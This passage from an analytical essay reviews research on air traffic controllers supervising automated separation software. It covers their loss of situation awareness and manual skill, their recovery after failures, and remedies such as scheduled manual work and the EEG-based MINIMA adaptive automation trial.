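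A silent failure also leaves the supervisor less time to act than a failure that triggers an alarm. Suppose the software fails to detect a conflict six minutes away, and the supervisor independently checks the whole sector every five minutes and never misses a conflict. The supervisor will find this one after two and a half minutes on average, with three and a half minutes left, and after five minutes at worst, with one minute left. An alarm at the moment of the fault would have left almost all six minutes. The example also assumes an ideal supervisor, who keeps making twelve careful checks an hour for years even though nearly every check finds nothing.

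Engineers can turn some silent failures into announced ones. The National Research Council's list of automation functions includes integrity checks, which compare one sensor or source with another, and confidence estimates for the system's own information. These would reveal a disagreement between radar and aircraft position reports, but not a mistake in the separation logic when the data were good. To catch that mistake, a second program would have to check the first and be different enough not to make the same one.

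### Watching traffic compared with directing it

Controllers who watch traffic also seem to understand it less well than controllers who direct it. Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2001 that controllers detected conflicts less well when they passively monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it. Berberian and colleagues cite a similar result from Galster and colleagues, who found that conflict detection dropped markedly under heavy traffic when pilots handled separation and controllers watched.

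Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, looked more closely at what changes when controllers are less involved. At the FAA's Technical Center in Atlantic City, they trained controllers on a generic high-altitude sector, Genera High, in four 40-minute practice runs. The researchers then varied the controllers' involvement and task load across four 30-minute experimental scenarios. They measured eye movements, workload, situation awareness and how the controllers organised the traffic in memory.

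The controllers' situation awareness was lower when they monitored, and it fell further as the task load rose. They reported a lower workload when monitoring but thought their awareness was the same in both roles.

That last finding is probably the most important for designing a takeover. If supervisors cannot tell that their picture has faded, they have no reason to refresh it while everything is working, and they may accept control too soon. Asking controllers whether they are ready would therefore be of doubtful value, even if they answered sincerely. External measures are also hard to interpret. In the same experiment, controllers scanned the display in a less structured way when they were actively in control and the load was high, so an orderly pattern of eye movements does not by itself show that a controller knows the traffic.

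Half an hour in an unfamiliar sector is a limited test. Controllers who knew the airspace well might keep a better picture of the traffic with less effort, since they would know where conflicts usually occur. But the loss of awareness appeared within 30 minutes, even though the controllers knew that researchers were measuring them. Several quiet hours on an ordinary night shift seem unlikely to produce a smaller loss.

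### What a supervisor knows when the software stops

Endsley and Rodgers provide the most detailed account of what controllers remember about traffic that someone else is controlling. They asked 20 experienced controllers at the Atlanta en route center to watch replays of 14 real losses of separation. Each controller saw three, all from airspace that controller was qualified to work. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the loss and stopped twice, two minutes before the loss and at the moment it happened. At each stop the screen went blank, and the controller marked every aircraft they could remember on an empty map of the sector and answered questions about each. The controllers knew that the replay would stop but not when.

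| What the controllers had to report | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Aircraft present in the sector | 67.1 |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 59.7 |
| Whether climbing, descending or level | 66.4 |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4 |
| Whether turning or flying straight | 35.1 |
| Speed, within 10 knots | 28.0 |
| Aircraft that had not yet completed a clearance | 23.2 |
| Aircraft about to leave the sector | 63.5 |
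| Pairs that had lost separation or soon would | 86.2 |

The percentages for altitude, heading and the other flight details apply only to the aircraft that a controller remembered. On average, there were about 13 aircraft in the sector and controllers reported 8. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that a controller taking over 13 aircraft would start out knowing the altitude of about five and the heading of about four.

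The controllers also misplaced aircraft by an average of 9.6 miles, nearly twice the horizontal separation minimum. Endsley and Rodgers thought the error might reflect how far aircraft had moved while the controller was looking at others, or result from the study's use of passive viewing. If the first explanation is right, the controllers' picture was about a minute old on average, since an airliner at 480 knots covers 9.6 miles in a little over a minute. A delay that long would be dangerous if two aircraft were closing head-on, though harmless if they were on the same route.

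The controllers did much better on the most important task, identifying pairs of aircraft that had lost separation or would lose it within two minutes. They identified 86 percent of these pairs, and the number of aircraft in the sector made no significant difference. Berberian and colleagues cite the study as evidence that controllers detect conflicts poorly when they watch passively, but the 86 percent figure does not support that reading very well. The controllers seem to have let many details go to keep track of the dangerous pairs, a sensible use of limited attention. However, Endsley and Rodgers did not count false alarms, so there was no penalty for naming too many pairs. The controllers also missed about one in seven pairs, which is a high rate when each miss is a loss of separation.

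The controllers identified fewer than a quarter of the aircraft with uncompleted clearances, meaning those still carrying out an instruction. This is more worrying for a takeover, because a supervisor who missed as many would probably not know which aircraft were waiting for a further instruction from the software when it stopped.

As the traffic grew, the controllers reported a smaller share of the aircraft and made more mistakes about most details of those they reported. The number of aircraft accounted for about a third of the variation in the share reported, while how hard the controllers thought the traffic would be to control accounted for only about 6 percent. The busiest replay had 23 aircraft when it was stopped, so the study cannot show how much a supervisor would know about 36 aircraft.

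These percentages do not isolate the effect of automation, because Endsley and Rodgers had no comparison group directing the same traffic, and controllers who direct it also forget a good deal. The test also measured memory with a blank screen. If the separation software failed and the radar display kept working, the controller could read an aircraft's altitude from its label. But if the controller needed four seconds to take in each aircraft, a first pass would take 52 seconds for 13 aircraft and 2 minutes 24 seconds for 36, and the controller would still have to compare the aircraft with each other.

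### Rebuilding the picture

Endsley defines three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the aircraft, understanding how they affect one another, and projecting what they will do next. A controller who takes over suddenly has to restore all three. Perception returns most quickly because the display supplies most of it. Understanding and projection depend on knowledge that is not on the display, such as why an aircraft is turning or what the next sector has agreed to accept.

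Controllers already take over full sectors at every shift change, usually with a briefing from the colleague they relieve. Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis by Rodgers and Nye of controller errors at en route centers over three and a half years, which found problems with these briefings in only 3 percent of cases. So a controller can take over an intact traffic picture from a colleague. But that colleague can explain their plans, wait for a quiet moment to hand over, and stay until the new controller is comfortable. Software that has just stopped can't do any of this, although its plans can stay on the display if its designers provided for that.

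Controllers normally acquire much of the traffic picture by actively controlling aircraft. Means and associates found in 1988 that controllers recalled twice as much flight data about aircraft they had controlled a great deal as about aircraft that had needed little control. A controller who only supervises an automated sector has controlled none of its aircraft, and so by this measure would remember less about all of them. *Monitoring* (2022), an article from CANSO, the trade body of air traffic service providers, describes controllers' expertise as building awareness from fairly raw data and separating aircraft with established techniques. It questions whether pushing them into a monitoring role is the right direction.

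The best-known evidence that a faded picture slows decisions comes from outside air traffic control. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task in which an expert system made or recommended the decisions, and then let the system fail. After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They also had lower situation awareness, which Endsley and Kiris thought was most likely because they had shifted from processing information actively to processing it passively.

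How far this applies to controllers is a matter of judgement. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) observed that recent research on automation was based on the view that general principles of interaction apply across different fields. It seems plausible that the effect has the same direction for controllers, but much less plausible that it has the same size, because navigation decisions of this kind come one at a time and can wait without the options getting worse. A controller's traffic keeps changing during the decision, so a delay can worsen the remaining choices, and a solution that was safe when the controller started thinking about it may no longer be safe when they give the instruction.

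Other fields show a similar pattern. Berberian and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Kessel, in which operators who had been outside the control loop before a critical event recovered more slowly and responded less accurately. They also cite Merat and Jamson's driving simulation, in which drivers reacted more slowly to critical events when the car was driving itself. Because such different tasks produced similar results, the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one simulator. None of these studies gives a recovery time in seconds that an engineer could use in a sector's safety case.

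### Which functions the software takes over

*Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) compared automation at four stages of handling information: collecting it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Engineers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the experiment, 72 people who were not professional controllers managed simulated traffic with help at one of these stages. Sethumadhavan had trained them on a simple simulator for the experiment, according to *Less automation better for controllers* (Wood, 2009).

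| Stage | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Colour-coded the altitudes of aircraft |
| Analysing information | Highlighted possible collisions |
| Selecting a decision and action | Recommended how to avoid a collision |
| Implementing the action | Resolved the collision automatically |

The simulation froze at random times, and participants had to recreate the traffic from memory, including each aircraft's location, altitude, heading, destination and call sign. Those who had worked with colour-coded altitudes remembered the traffic far better than the rest. When the automation became unreliable, they were also significantly quicker to detect an approaching collision than each of the other groups.

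*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, the dissertation on the experiment, reports that lower awareness of altitude and destination statistically accounted for the slower detection. This fits the theory that people react late because they have lost the picture, but this kind of analysis cannot rule out that a third factor, such as general inattention, caused both.

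Sethumadhavan expected that people who had seen the automation fail would be more careful, so she tested them on another scenario in which it failed. The groups with more automation still had lower awareness and were still slower to detect the failure. She called the result shocking. It suggests that complacency is only part of the explanation. People who no longer trust the software can check it more often, but if it still does the analysis, they get no more practice at following the traffic than before.

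Other evidence about experience is more encouraging. In a laboratory study by Bahner and colleagues, cited by Berberian and colleagues, training that exposed people to rare failures in a simulated process control task significantly reduced complacency. The two findings are compatible if people can learn to check more without quickly learning to understand more. It is a separate question whether such training works for controllers, or whether another remedy does, such as automation that returns tasks to them from time to time.

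The difference Sethumadhavan reported is between colour-coding and the three higher levels of automation, so it does not show that each step up in automation makes matters worse. Highlighting possible collisions was enough to slow participants down when the highlighting failed, even though they still had to solve each problem themselves. One likely reason is that participants with colour-coding still had to look for collisions, while the other three kinds of software did this for them. Controllers already use tools that identify possible conflicts, so some of this slowing may occur in ordinary centres today when those tools fail.

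Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, also compared the stages, with partly different results. Their participants alternated between automated and manual periods. During the automated periods, they controlled traffic better when the automation helped them acquire information or implement actions than when it helped them analyse information. In the manual periods that followed, which are closer to a takeover, they did better after automation of acquisition or analysis.

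So help with analysis seems to have hindered people while they had it and left them comparatively well prepared when they lost it. This is hard to reconcile with Sethumadhavan's finding that highlighted collisions slowed detection, but the two experiments measured different things. Perry and colleagues' participants returned to manual control as part of the planned alternation, while Sethumadhavan's had to notice that the software had failed. People who know the software is off will look for conflicts, whatever it was doing before.

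The results on implementing actions also seem to conflict because the software did different things in different studies. Perry and colleagues treated implementation as one of the simpler functions. In Sethumadhavan's experiment, the implementation software resolved collisions by itself, so it also found the problem and chose the solution. A controller whose computer only transmits the clearances they have chosen still makes every decision. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 work was consistent with this. Automating the sending of clearances would therefore be safer than automating the choice of them, even though a simple scale of automation might rank sending as the highest level.

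### Whether more automation always means a worse recovery

In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Christopher Wickens (2021) compares working automation to a standing tree and a failure to its fall. He argues that the more the automation does, the more it helps while it is correct and the more harm it causes when it fails. This does not imply that less automation is better overall, because a large benefit on every normal day might outweigh a large harm on a very rare bad one.

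The main statistical support comes from Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, who combined the results of 18 experiments in 2014. At higher degrees of automation, people performed better in routine conditions and their workload tended to fall, but they performed worse when the automation failed and had lower situation awareness. These problems seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. If so, controllers can fairly safely lose software that points out a conflict, but not software that decides how to solve it.

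Combining experiments increases statistical power but does not make them more realistic. Most research of this kind uses simplified tasks and people who have learned them within hours. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning made this objection in 2020, using results from licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the trade-off that the laboratory work predicted, and they concluded that it might not apply to complex work. Professional operators work in teams, know the plant well and have procedures for faults, and any of these could protect them from the effects seen in students using a simple display.

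Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the claim. They objected to Jamieson and Skraaning's choice of automation and their method of measuring situation awareness. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off, and it might have had too few participants to detect one. They added that the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack claim some support.

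The reply makes a good case that the power plant study did not refute the claim. It does not establish that the claim holds for professionals in realistic work, and it acknowledges that more research is needed there. Finding no effect in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists, but laboratory results are a poor guide to how large the effect will be in a control room.

Air traffic control falls between the two settings. Controllers are highly trained, like the reactor operators. But Metzger and Parasuraman's participants were qualified controllers, and they still did worse at detecting the conflict when the aid was imperfect, so expertise alone does not seem to protect people. A reactor crew also often has time to consult a procedure and discuss the fault, while a controller with three minutes before a loss of separation has to rely mostly on what they already know of the traffic.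 If professional teams avoid the trade-off because they have time to recover their understanding, controllers in a dense sector would not have that protection.

Imperfect automation can also be better than none. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports a trial with 24 participants, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Each participant worked manually, with reliable advice on resolving conflicts, and with unreliable advice that left either a short or a long time before a secondary conflict. The aid improved performance and reduced workload.

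Few of the other experiments make this useful distinction between short and long intervals. How much automation a controller can safely recover from probably depends on the interval as much as on the stage at which the automation works.

Controllers probably recover more slowly when the software that fails was finding and solving conflicts than when it was only presenting information or transmitting their decisions. It is much less certain that every further increase in automation makes recovery worse. This uncertainty may matter little in practice for the systems that SESAR and NASA have in mind, because their software would perform all the stages, and slower recovery would be expected even if only the first claim is true.

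### From one missed conflict to a stopped system

Most of the controller experiments test small failures, in which an aid misses a conflict or gives poor advice while everything else continues to work. These experiments are informative about silent failures, but a complete stop of the separation software would differ from the failures tested in almost every respect that affects recovery.

| | Missed conflict | Complete stop with an alarm |
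|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Slow, and may not happen | A few seconds |
| Traffic to understand | Two aircraft and those near them | The whole sector |
| Work to do | Often one clearance | Every conflict from then on |
| Help from the software | It still handles the rest | None |

The laboratory detection times cannot serve even as a rough guide to recovery response times after a complete stop, because they leave out most of the work. When the automation misses a single conflict, the controller may end the emergency by finding it and turning one aircraft. After a complete stop, the controller also has to handle the conflicts that follow. By the earlier calculation, in a sector with 30 randomly moving aircraft, another conflict would need resolving after less than a minute and a half on average.

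Several features of the experiments probably make people look better at noticing failures than they would be in service. Participants in a study of automation are likely to suspect that it will fail, and they don't have to wait long. Half an hour is too short to produce the boredom of a night shift, and no session can reproduce years without a failure. Other features have the opposite effect. Trained students lack controllers' experience, and participants working alone have no colleague who may notice the problem first, as they would in a real centre. There is no good way to estimate how far these biases cancel out.

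Small samples further limit the conclusions, and severely limit those about safety. If 20 controllers faced a sudden system failure and all recovered in time, the true share who would fail to recover could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 72 controllers, it could be as high as 4 percent. To show that fewer than one controller in 1,000 would fail to recover, researchers would need to test about 3,000 controllers, all of whom recovered.

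Researchers cannot collect 3,000 observations of a first failure by testing 20 controllers 150 times each, because a person can experience a first failure only once and afterwards knows that failures are part of the exercise. Experiments with small groups can still show which of two designs leaves controllers slower if the difference is large, but they are much less suited to proving that a design is safe.

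The evidence is also limited by its age. Most of the experiments with controllers date from 1997 to 2009 and used displays and tools that designers have since changed. Better displays might help controllers rebuild the traffic picture faster, particularly if they showed which clearances were still in progress, but longer experience of reliable tools might make controllers slower to notice a failure.

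The National Research Council wanted human factors specialists to have a simulation facility for its proposed studies of rare emergencies. In the most useful trial there, qualified controllers would supervise reliable software through many ordinary shifts, and during one of them the software would stop without warning while the sector was full. This trial would be expensive.

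## Loss of manual skill over years of automated work

After a few hours of supervising software, a controller may have lost track of the traffic but can rebuild awareness of it during the same shift. After years of supervising, the controller may also have lost the ability to work traffic by hand, which takes retraining to recover. The experiments on supervising controllers measured only the loss of awareness, because their participants were either working controllers or people who had just learned the task. Recovery times from these experiments are therefore likely to be too short for someone who last separated aircraft by hand years ago.

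In the earlier example, a well-practiced controller recovered in 110 seconds. If lack of practice makes every step except noticing the failure take 50% longer, the total rises to 155 seconds. With three minutes available, that leaves 25 seconds, and if the aircraft need 40 seconds to respond, they lose separation.

Slower work also reduces how much traffic a controller can handle. In the model sector with 30 randomly moving aircraft, each conflict took one minute to solve, and conflicts took up 43.5 minutes of each hour. If each takes a minute and a half, they need 65 minutes, so the controller falls further behind every hour. Counting only the time spent solving conflicts, the most aircraft one controller could manage falls from 35 to 28. In the National Research Council's model, lost skill only lengthens the recovery time, but on these assumptions it also lowers the manual capacity share.

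### The skills a handback needs

A controller who takes back a sector has to predict where the aircraft will go, decide which conflicts to solve first, choose safe clearances and speak them fast enough to keep up. Controllers would get little practice at most of this if separation were automated.

| Skill | Use after a failure | Practice while the software works |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting flight paths | Finding the pairs of aircraft that will conflict | Little, because the software finds them |
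| Ordering conflicts | Dealing with the most urgent pair first | Almost none, because few conflicts reach the controller |
| Choosing clearances | Solving one conflict without creating another | Some, if the controller still approves each solution |
| Speaking at speed | Giving clearances by voice and checking pilots' replies | Little, once data link carries routine messages |

Skill at predicting conflicts will probably fade early, since controllers find it hard even with daily practice. The ability to rank conflicts by urgency would probably fade with it, because ranking them requires estimating when each will happen. Radio speech should last better, but controllers could lose the ability to keep up on a busy frequency, where they plan the next call while listening for a pilot who reads back the wrong level. Pilots would also be out of practice at radio calls if most of their messages came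 by data link, so each exchange might take longer for both pilot and controller.

The National Research Council saw little danger in the automation of the 1990s, which mostly handled data entry. Controllers may have become worse at collecting data by hand, but automatic handoffs and better radar displays had made the system safer and more efficient. The panel was more concerned that controllers who relied on tools that recommend solutions to conflicts might lose their own skill at solving them, and it called for urgent research on this. Better predictions might improve that skill, but only if controllers still work out the solutions themselves.

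The panel also describes a 1992 study by Manning and Broach, who asked controllers familiar with the plans for future automation which abilities it would require. The controllers rated the ability to translate and interpret data as extremely important. They expected numerical reasoning to matter less, because computers would do the calculations. Their ratings of spatial reasoning, verbal reasoning and selective attention were mixed, but they all agreed that controllers would need some of each, particularly to take over from the automation. Employers would therefore have to select controllers partly for abilities they would seldom use.

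### How far research on other skills applies

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles and found substantial losses when people stopped practising. They expressed the loss as an effect size:

d = (average score after disuse − average score after training) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), was −0.01 immediately after training and reached −1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal distribution, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations takes an average performer to about the 8th percentile of scores at the end of training.

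Arthur and colleagues also found that skill declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. Both findings are unfavourable for controllers, whose work is mostly cognitive and whose clearances must be accurate. But skill lasted better on natural tasks than on artificial ones, which may count in controllers' favour.

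The figure of −1.4 is a poor forecast for an experienced controller because it comes from many kinds of task, and ten years of daily work probably fix a skill much more firmly than a short course does. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a 2025 meta-analysis, criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most with short periods of disuse. It covers far more evidence, 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, but concerns skills with a motor component, which play a small part in a controller's work.

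Engineers also cannot convert an effect size into seconds unless they know how much controllers' times vary. If controllers who are in practice took an average of 20 seconds to choose a clearance, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations would add 7 seconds. If the standard deviation were 15 seconds, the same loss would add 21 seconds.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they too supervise reliable automation for years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without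 a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots might keep these cognitive skills better if they actively followed what the automation was doing.

Casner and colleagues' result is discouraging for air traffic control, where nearly all the work resembles what the pilots found difficult. However, they had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not show how much skill each had lost. Pilots also still do some flying by hand, while a controller under full automation might go a year without separating any aircraft.

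### What is known about controllers

The National Research Council wrote in 1998 that the size of the decline in air traffic control skills was not well known, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured it since. The most important case cannot be measured yet, because no controllers have spent years supervising software that makes the separation decisions. Researchers could test controllers who return to work after a long absence, or test the same controllers' manual skills every year after a new tool is introduced. Either would provide better evidence than a comparison with pilots.

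*The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (Hendrikse, 2025), a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Cape Town, combined reviews of research and legislation with a qualitative survey of controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. In an article that allAfrica carried in August 2026, Hendrikse lists diminishing manual skills among the survey's key findings. She also warns that controllers who rely too heavily on automation may no longer have the experience to control traffic procedurally, which means separating aircraft by position reports and timings instead of radar.

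The survey records controllers' opinions rather than their measured performance. What the respondents said is also in some doubt, because Hendrikse attributes the point about manual skills to the research literature, not the survey, in her thesis abstract. Controllers' opinions still have some value, since they know which tasks they no longer practise. But the controllers in Willems and Truitt's experiment did not notice that their awareness had fallen, and people may similarly misjudge their own skill.

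### Controllers who have only supervised

Controllers who qualify after SESAR's planned move to level 4 might never separate live traffic themselves, in which case they would never develop the manual skill that older colleagues could lose. If careers last 30 years and recruitment is steady, these newer controllers would make up a third of the staff ten years after the change and all of it after thirty. Instructors with manual experience would be retiring over the same period.

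Trials held soon after the change would therefore make the fallback look more reliable than it would later be. Veterans might resume control successfully using skills from their earlier careers, and a regulator might approve the system on that basis. The fallback would then weaken each year even if the software and procedures stayed the same. Something similar had already happened at the European centre where newer controllers had no training for a total loss of radar.

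Employers could teach recruits to control traffic by hand before they start supervising. The five-month NATS course gives an idea of the minimum effort. But recruits who then went straight into supervision would have had little practice at their new skill. They would resemble the people in skill-decay experiments much more than today's controllers do, so the large losses that Arthur and colleagues found may be a better guide to how they would perform.

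Licensing could hide the loss of manual skill. In its *Automation roadmap*, the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects licensing to change as controllers qualify for the system rather than for specific sectors. A controller could then be an excellent supervisor and hold a valid licence without being able to separate the aircraft in a full sector by hand. If the safety case names controllers as the fallback, their licence should include a regular manual test with as much traffic as they might have to take back.

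AUTOPACE, a SESAR research project, studied how to train controllers for highly automated work. Its researchers defined likely scenarios for 2050, with the system working normally and abnormally, and developed a psychological model of how human thinking and automation interact. They then used the model in a preliminary hazard assessment meant to help refine the training. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, their main proposal was to add psychological training to controllers' technical training.

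Psychological training seems sensible, because a sudden failure after months of quiet work would test a controller's composure as well as technique. The SESAR Joint Undertaking also lists overcoming the fear of system failure among the challenges of automation. Less fear might help controllers act promptly, but training that convinced them that failures almost never happen would encourage complacency. Psychological training also cannot replace manual practice, because a calm controller still has to know which of 40 aircraft to turn.

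### Whether recovery can avoid skills that fade

The National Research Council recommended that recovery not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. Taken literally, this rules out a return to manual separation after years of automation. But the panel also called for recurrent training wherever a system requires manual recovery. These positions are compatible only if training can keep the skills from degrading.

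How often controllers would need that training depends on how fast their skills decline, which is unknown. Suppose that a refresher course restores a controller's score to 100 and that a safe takeover requires at least 80. If the score falls by 10 percent a month, the controller needs a refresher about every nine weeks, and if it falls by 5 percent a month, about every 19 weeks. The panel cites a 1989 model by Rose that gives guidelines for how often people should practise, but planners would need to know how fast controllers' skills decline to apply it with confidence.

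Refreshers also provide little practice compared with daily work. In the model sector with 15 aircraft, a controller who works 1,000 hours a year by hand solves about 10,500 conflicts. Five six-hour days in a simulator with the same traffic would provide 315, or 3 percent as many. Instructors can make each hour more useful by choosing harder conflicts, but the panel noted that emergencies are too varied to train for all of them.

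Some manual work on live traffic might help more. Pilots of automated aircraft must already show in recurrent checks that they can fly by hand. The panel thought that short manual periods, which researchers have tested mainly as a remedy for inattention, might also preserve controllers' skill. In a sector with more aircraft than a controller can handle by hand, however, managers would first have to reduce traffic, which would give up some of the capacity the automation was meant to provide.

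Designers could instead reduce what controllers have to do from memory. If an independent conflict detector kept working after the separation software failed, controllers would not have to find every conflict themselves. They would still have to solve the conflicts, so they would need to keep solving them in normal operations. SESAR's level 3 and ARGOS would both leave controllers some of this work, and ARGOS might preserve the most difficult skills particularly well because controllers would handle the complex situations. But regularly handling eight aircraft would not fully prepare a controller to handle 23.

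Recovery could also rely on procedures that require little prediction, such as the preset holding patterns that served as Sydney's fallback. Controllers and pilots would still have to rehearse them, since people also forget procedures they rarely use. Another option is a second program for keeping aircraft separated, whose performance would not decline through disuse. If it had its own power supply and did not share the first program's errors, it could take over when the first failed. Controllers would then not have to take back the full traffic, but they could hardly do so if both programs failed.

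## Keeping controllers engaged so that they can take over

Refresher courses can help controllers stay able to separate aircraft by hand, but they do little for a controller whose software fails after three quiet hours on shift. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep controllers involved with the traffic while the automation is still working. These methods affect different parts of the recovery response time.

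| Remedy | What the controller does while the software works | What it should speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual work | Takes over a task for a few minutes at set times | Noticing |
| Adaptive automation | Takes over tasks when measurements suggest that attention has dropped | Noticing and rebuilding the picture |
| Questions about the traffic | Answers questions about the aircraft on the display | Rebuilding the picture |
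| Flight-by-flight automation | Controls some of the aircraft all the time | Rebuilding the picture, deciding and transmitting |

In the earlier example of a 110-second recovery, the controller took 80 seconds to notice the failure and rebuild the picture. A remedy that halved both times would save 40 seconds, which is how long the aircraft in that example needed to respond to a clearance. It would save less after a failure that set off a loud alarm, because even a bored controller would notice the alarm quickly.

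### Manual work at set times

The simplest remedy is to switch some of the automation off for a while. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy published the best-known test of this in 1996. In a flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to catch the engine faults that it missed. Some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. After the automation resumed the task, they caught significantly more of its failures than before.

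One group took over from the automation at a fixed time. In another, people took over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. This was an early form of adaptive automation, in which tasks pass between person and machine according to the person's state or workload. Both arrangements improved monitoring. The fixed schedule is easier to run because nobody has to measure performance, but it also interrupts people who are monitoring well.

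The engine task is a fair model of a silent failure but a poor model of a full sector. An operator can glance at a gauge to see whether an engine is healthy, but a controller who looks at only one aircraft learns little about whether it will meet another. A controller's knowledge of particular aircraft also goes out of date as the traffic changes. If aircraft take 12 minutes to cross a sector, every aircraft the controller handled during a manual period will have left within 12 minutes of its end, though the habit of looking for trouble may last longer.

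In Brian Hilburn's 1996 research, controllers worked with a computer aid for planning descents. Their workload was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. This suggests that controllers can work with an aid that is on only some of the time, but the finding is evidence about workload, not recovery from a failure.

Manual periods also reduce capacity. If a sector carries 36 aircraft with automation and 18 by hand, ten manual minutes in every hour would cut the average load to 33 aircraft, a loss of about 8 percent. The real loss would be larger, because managers would have to reduce traffic before each manual period began. The controller could instead take back only part of the traffic, which would reduce capacity less but also give less practice at the full load.

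### Timing the manual work by brain activity

MINIMA, a SESAR project, tried to hand work back to controllers only when their attention had dropped. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) led it, with the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the University of Bologna. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the project started from the premise that nobody could guarantee that software would resolve every conflict or that every aircraft would keep precisely to its planned path, so someone would have to watch for exceptions.

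*Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, held in Forlì in November 2017. Fifteen controllers from ENAV, the Italian air traffic provider, took part, and the researchers analysed data from 13. They left out one controller because of repeated software crashes and another, a late substitute, because of lack of time.

The controllers supervised arrivals and departures around an airport. Planning software agreed a path and timetable with each arriving aircraft's own computer and sent the instructions. It guaranteed that arrivals would not conflict only at the point where their routes merged, so conflicts could occasionally occur elsewhere. Each runway had about 30 arrivals and 15 departures an hour. The researchers told the controllers to step in only if aircraft were in danger of losing separation, which near an airport meant coming within 3 nautical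 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

Each controller worked two 45-minute runs, in random order. In the baseline run the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other run, a program that the project called the Vigilance and Attention Controller adjusted it as follows:

1. Fifteen electrodes on the head recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method known as electroencephalography or EEG.
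2. The program measured the strength of the signal in three frequency bands. It set the bands for each person, using a minute's recording with closed eyes.
3. Every 30 seconds it turned these measurements into a vigilance score, using a 15-minute calibration on the same person.
4. Every five minutes it classed the controller's recent vigilance as low or high.
5. If vigilance was low and automation was high, it lowered the automation. If vigilance was high, it raised the automation again.

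When the level of automation was lowered, controllers managed some traffic by hand and had a larger area to watch. The system could also point out aircraft they had not looked at and possible losses of separation.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) presents the same approach in a scientific journal. Such an interface is passive: it picks up brain activity that the person produces anyway and needs no deliberate command. Controllers do not have to judge their own alertness, which is an advantage because those in Willems and Truitt's experiment did not notice that their awareness had fallen.

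### What the trial found

The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adaptive system had no effect.

| Measure | Result in the adaptive run, compared with the baseline | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | Higher | 0.042 |
| Share of time classed as low vigilance | Lower | 0.0027 |
| Number of eye fixations per second | Lower | 0.034 |
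| Delay before first looking at a new aircraft | Shorter | 0.045 |
| Share of time without a loss of separation | Lower | 0.050 |
| Overall workload, as controllers rated it | Higher (43 against 38) | 0.553 |

The first four are the project's main measures. A common correction for running four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the fall in low-vigilance time passes. That result is partly circular, because the brain signals that triggered the return of work were also used to measure whether returning it had helped. It shows that the system could control its own index, but some of the change might reflect clicking through menus rather than greater readiness to take over.

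The eye measurements are a more independent check, though not all are easy to interpret. Berberian and colleagues predicted fewer fixations per second, reasoning that attentive people look at each thing for longer. But they concede that more fixations might at first seem to indicate more active monitoring.

The delay before a controller first looks at a new aircraft matters more for a takeover. It averaged 390, apparently in seconds, or six and a half minutes, in low-vigilance periods of the baseline run. In high-vigilance periods of the adaptive run it averaged 249, or just over four minutes. With 45 flights an hour at each runway, these delays imply that the display would show about five aircraft per runway that the controller had never looked at in the first case, and about three in the second. A late look was often harmless because the aircraft appeared outside the controlled area, and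 an eye tracker cannot detect what someone notices in peripheral vision. Even so, a controller who had to take over at a random moment would probably find some aircraft entirely unfamiliar.

The safety result was worse in the adaptive run than in the baseline run. During high-vigilance periods, aircraft were free of any loss of separation for an average of 82 percent of the time in the adaptive run, compared with 97 percent in the baseline run. Berberian and colleagues advise great caution with these figures and think it would probably be best to leave them out, because some controllers had the impression that aircraft were ignoring their instructions and may have stopped giving them. The researchers later found that the system had carried out every instruction. Their doubts are reasonable, but without these figures the trial has no usable evidence that more vigilant controllers kept aircraft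 apart any better.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking nevertheless lists "improved safety and performance" and greater situation awareness among MINIMA's benefits. The evaluation does not support the claim of improved safety and performance. Its evidence for greater situation awareness is indirect, since the researchers did not stop the runs to test what controllers knew about the traffic.

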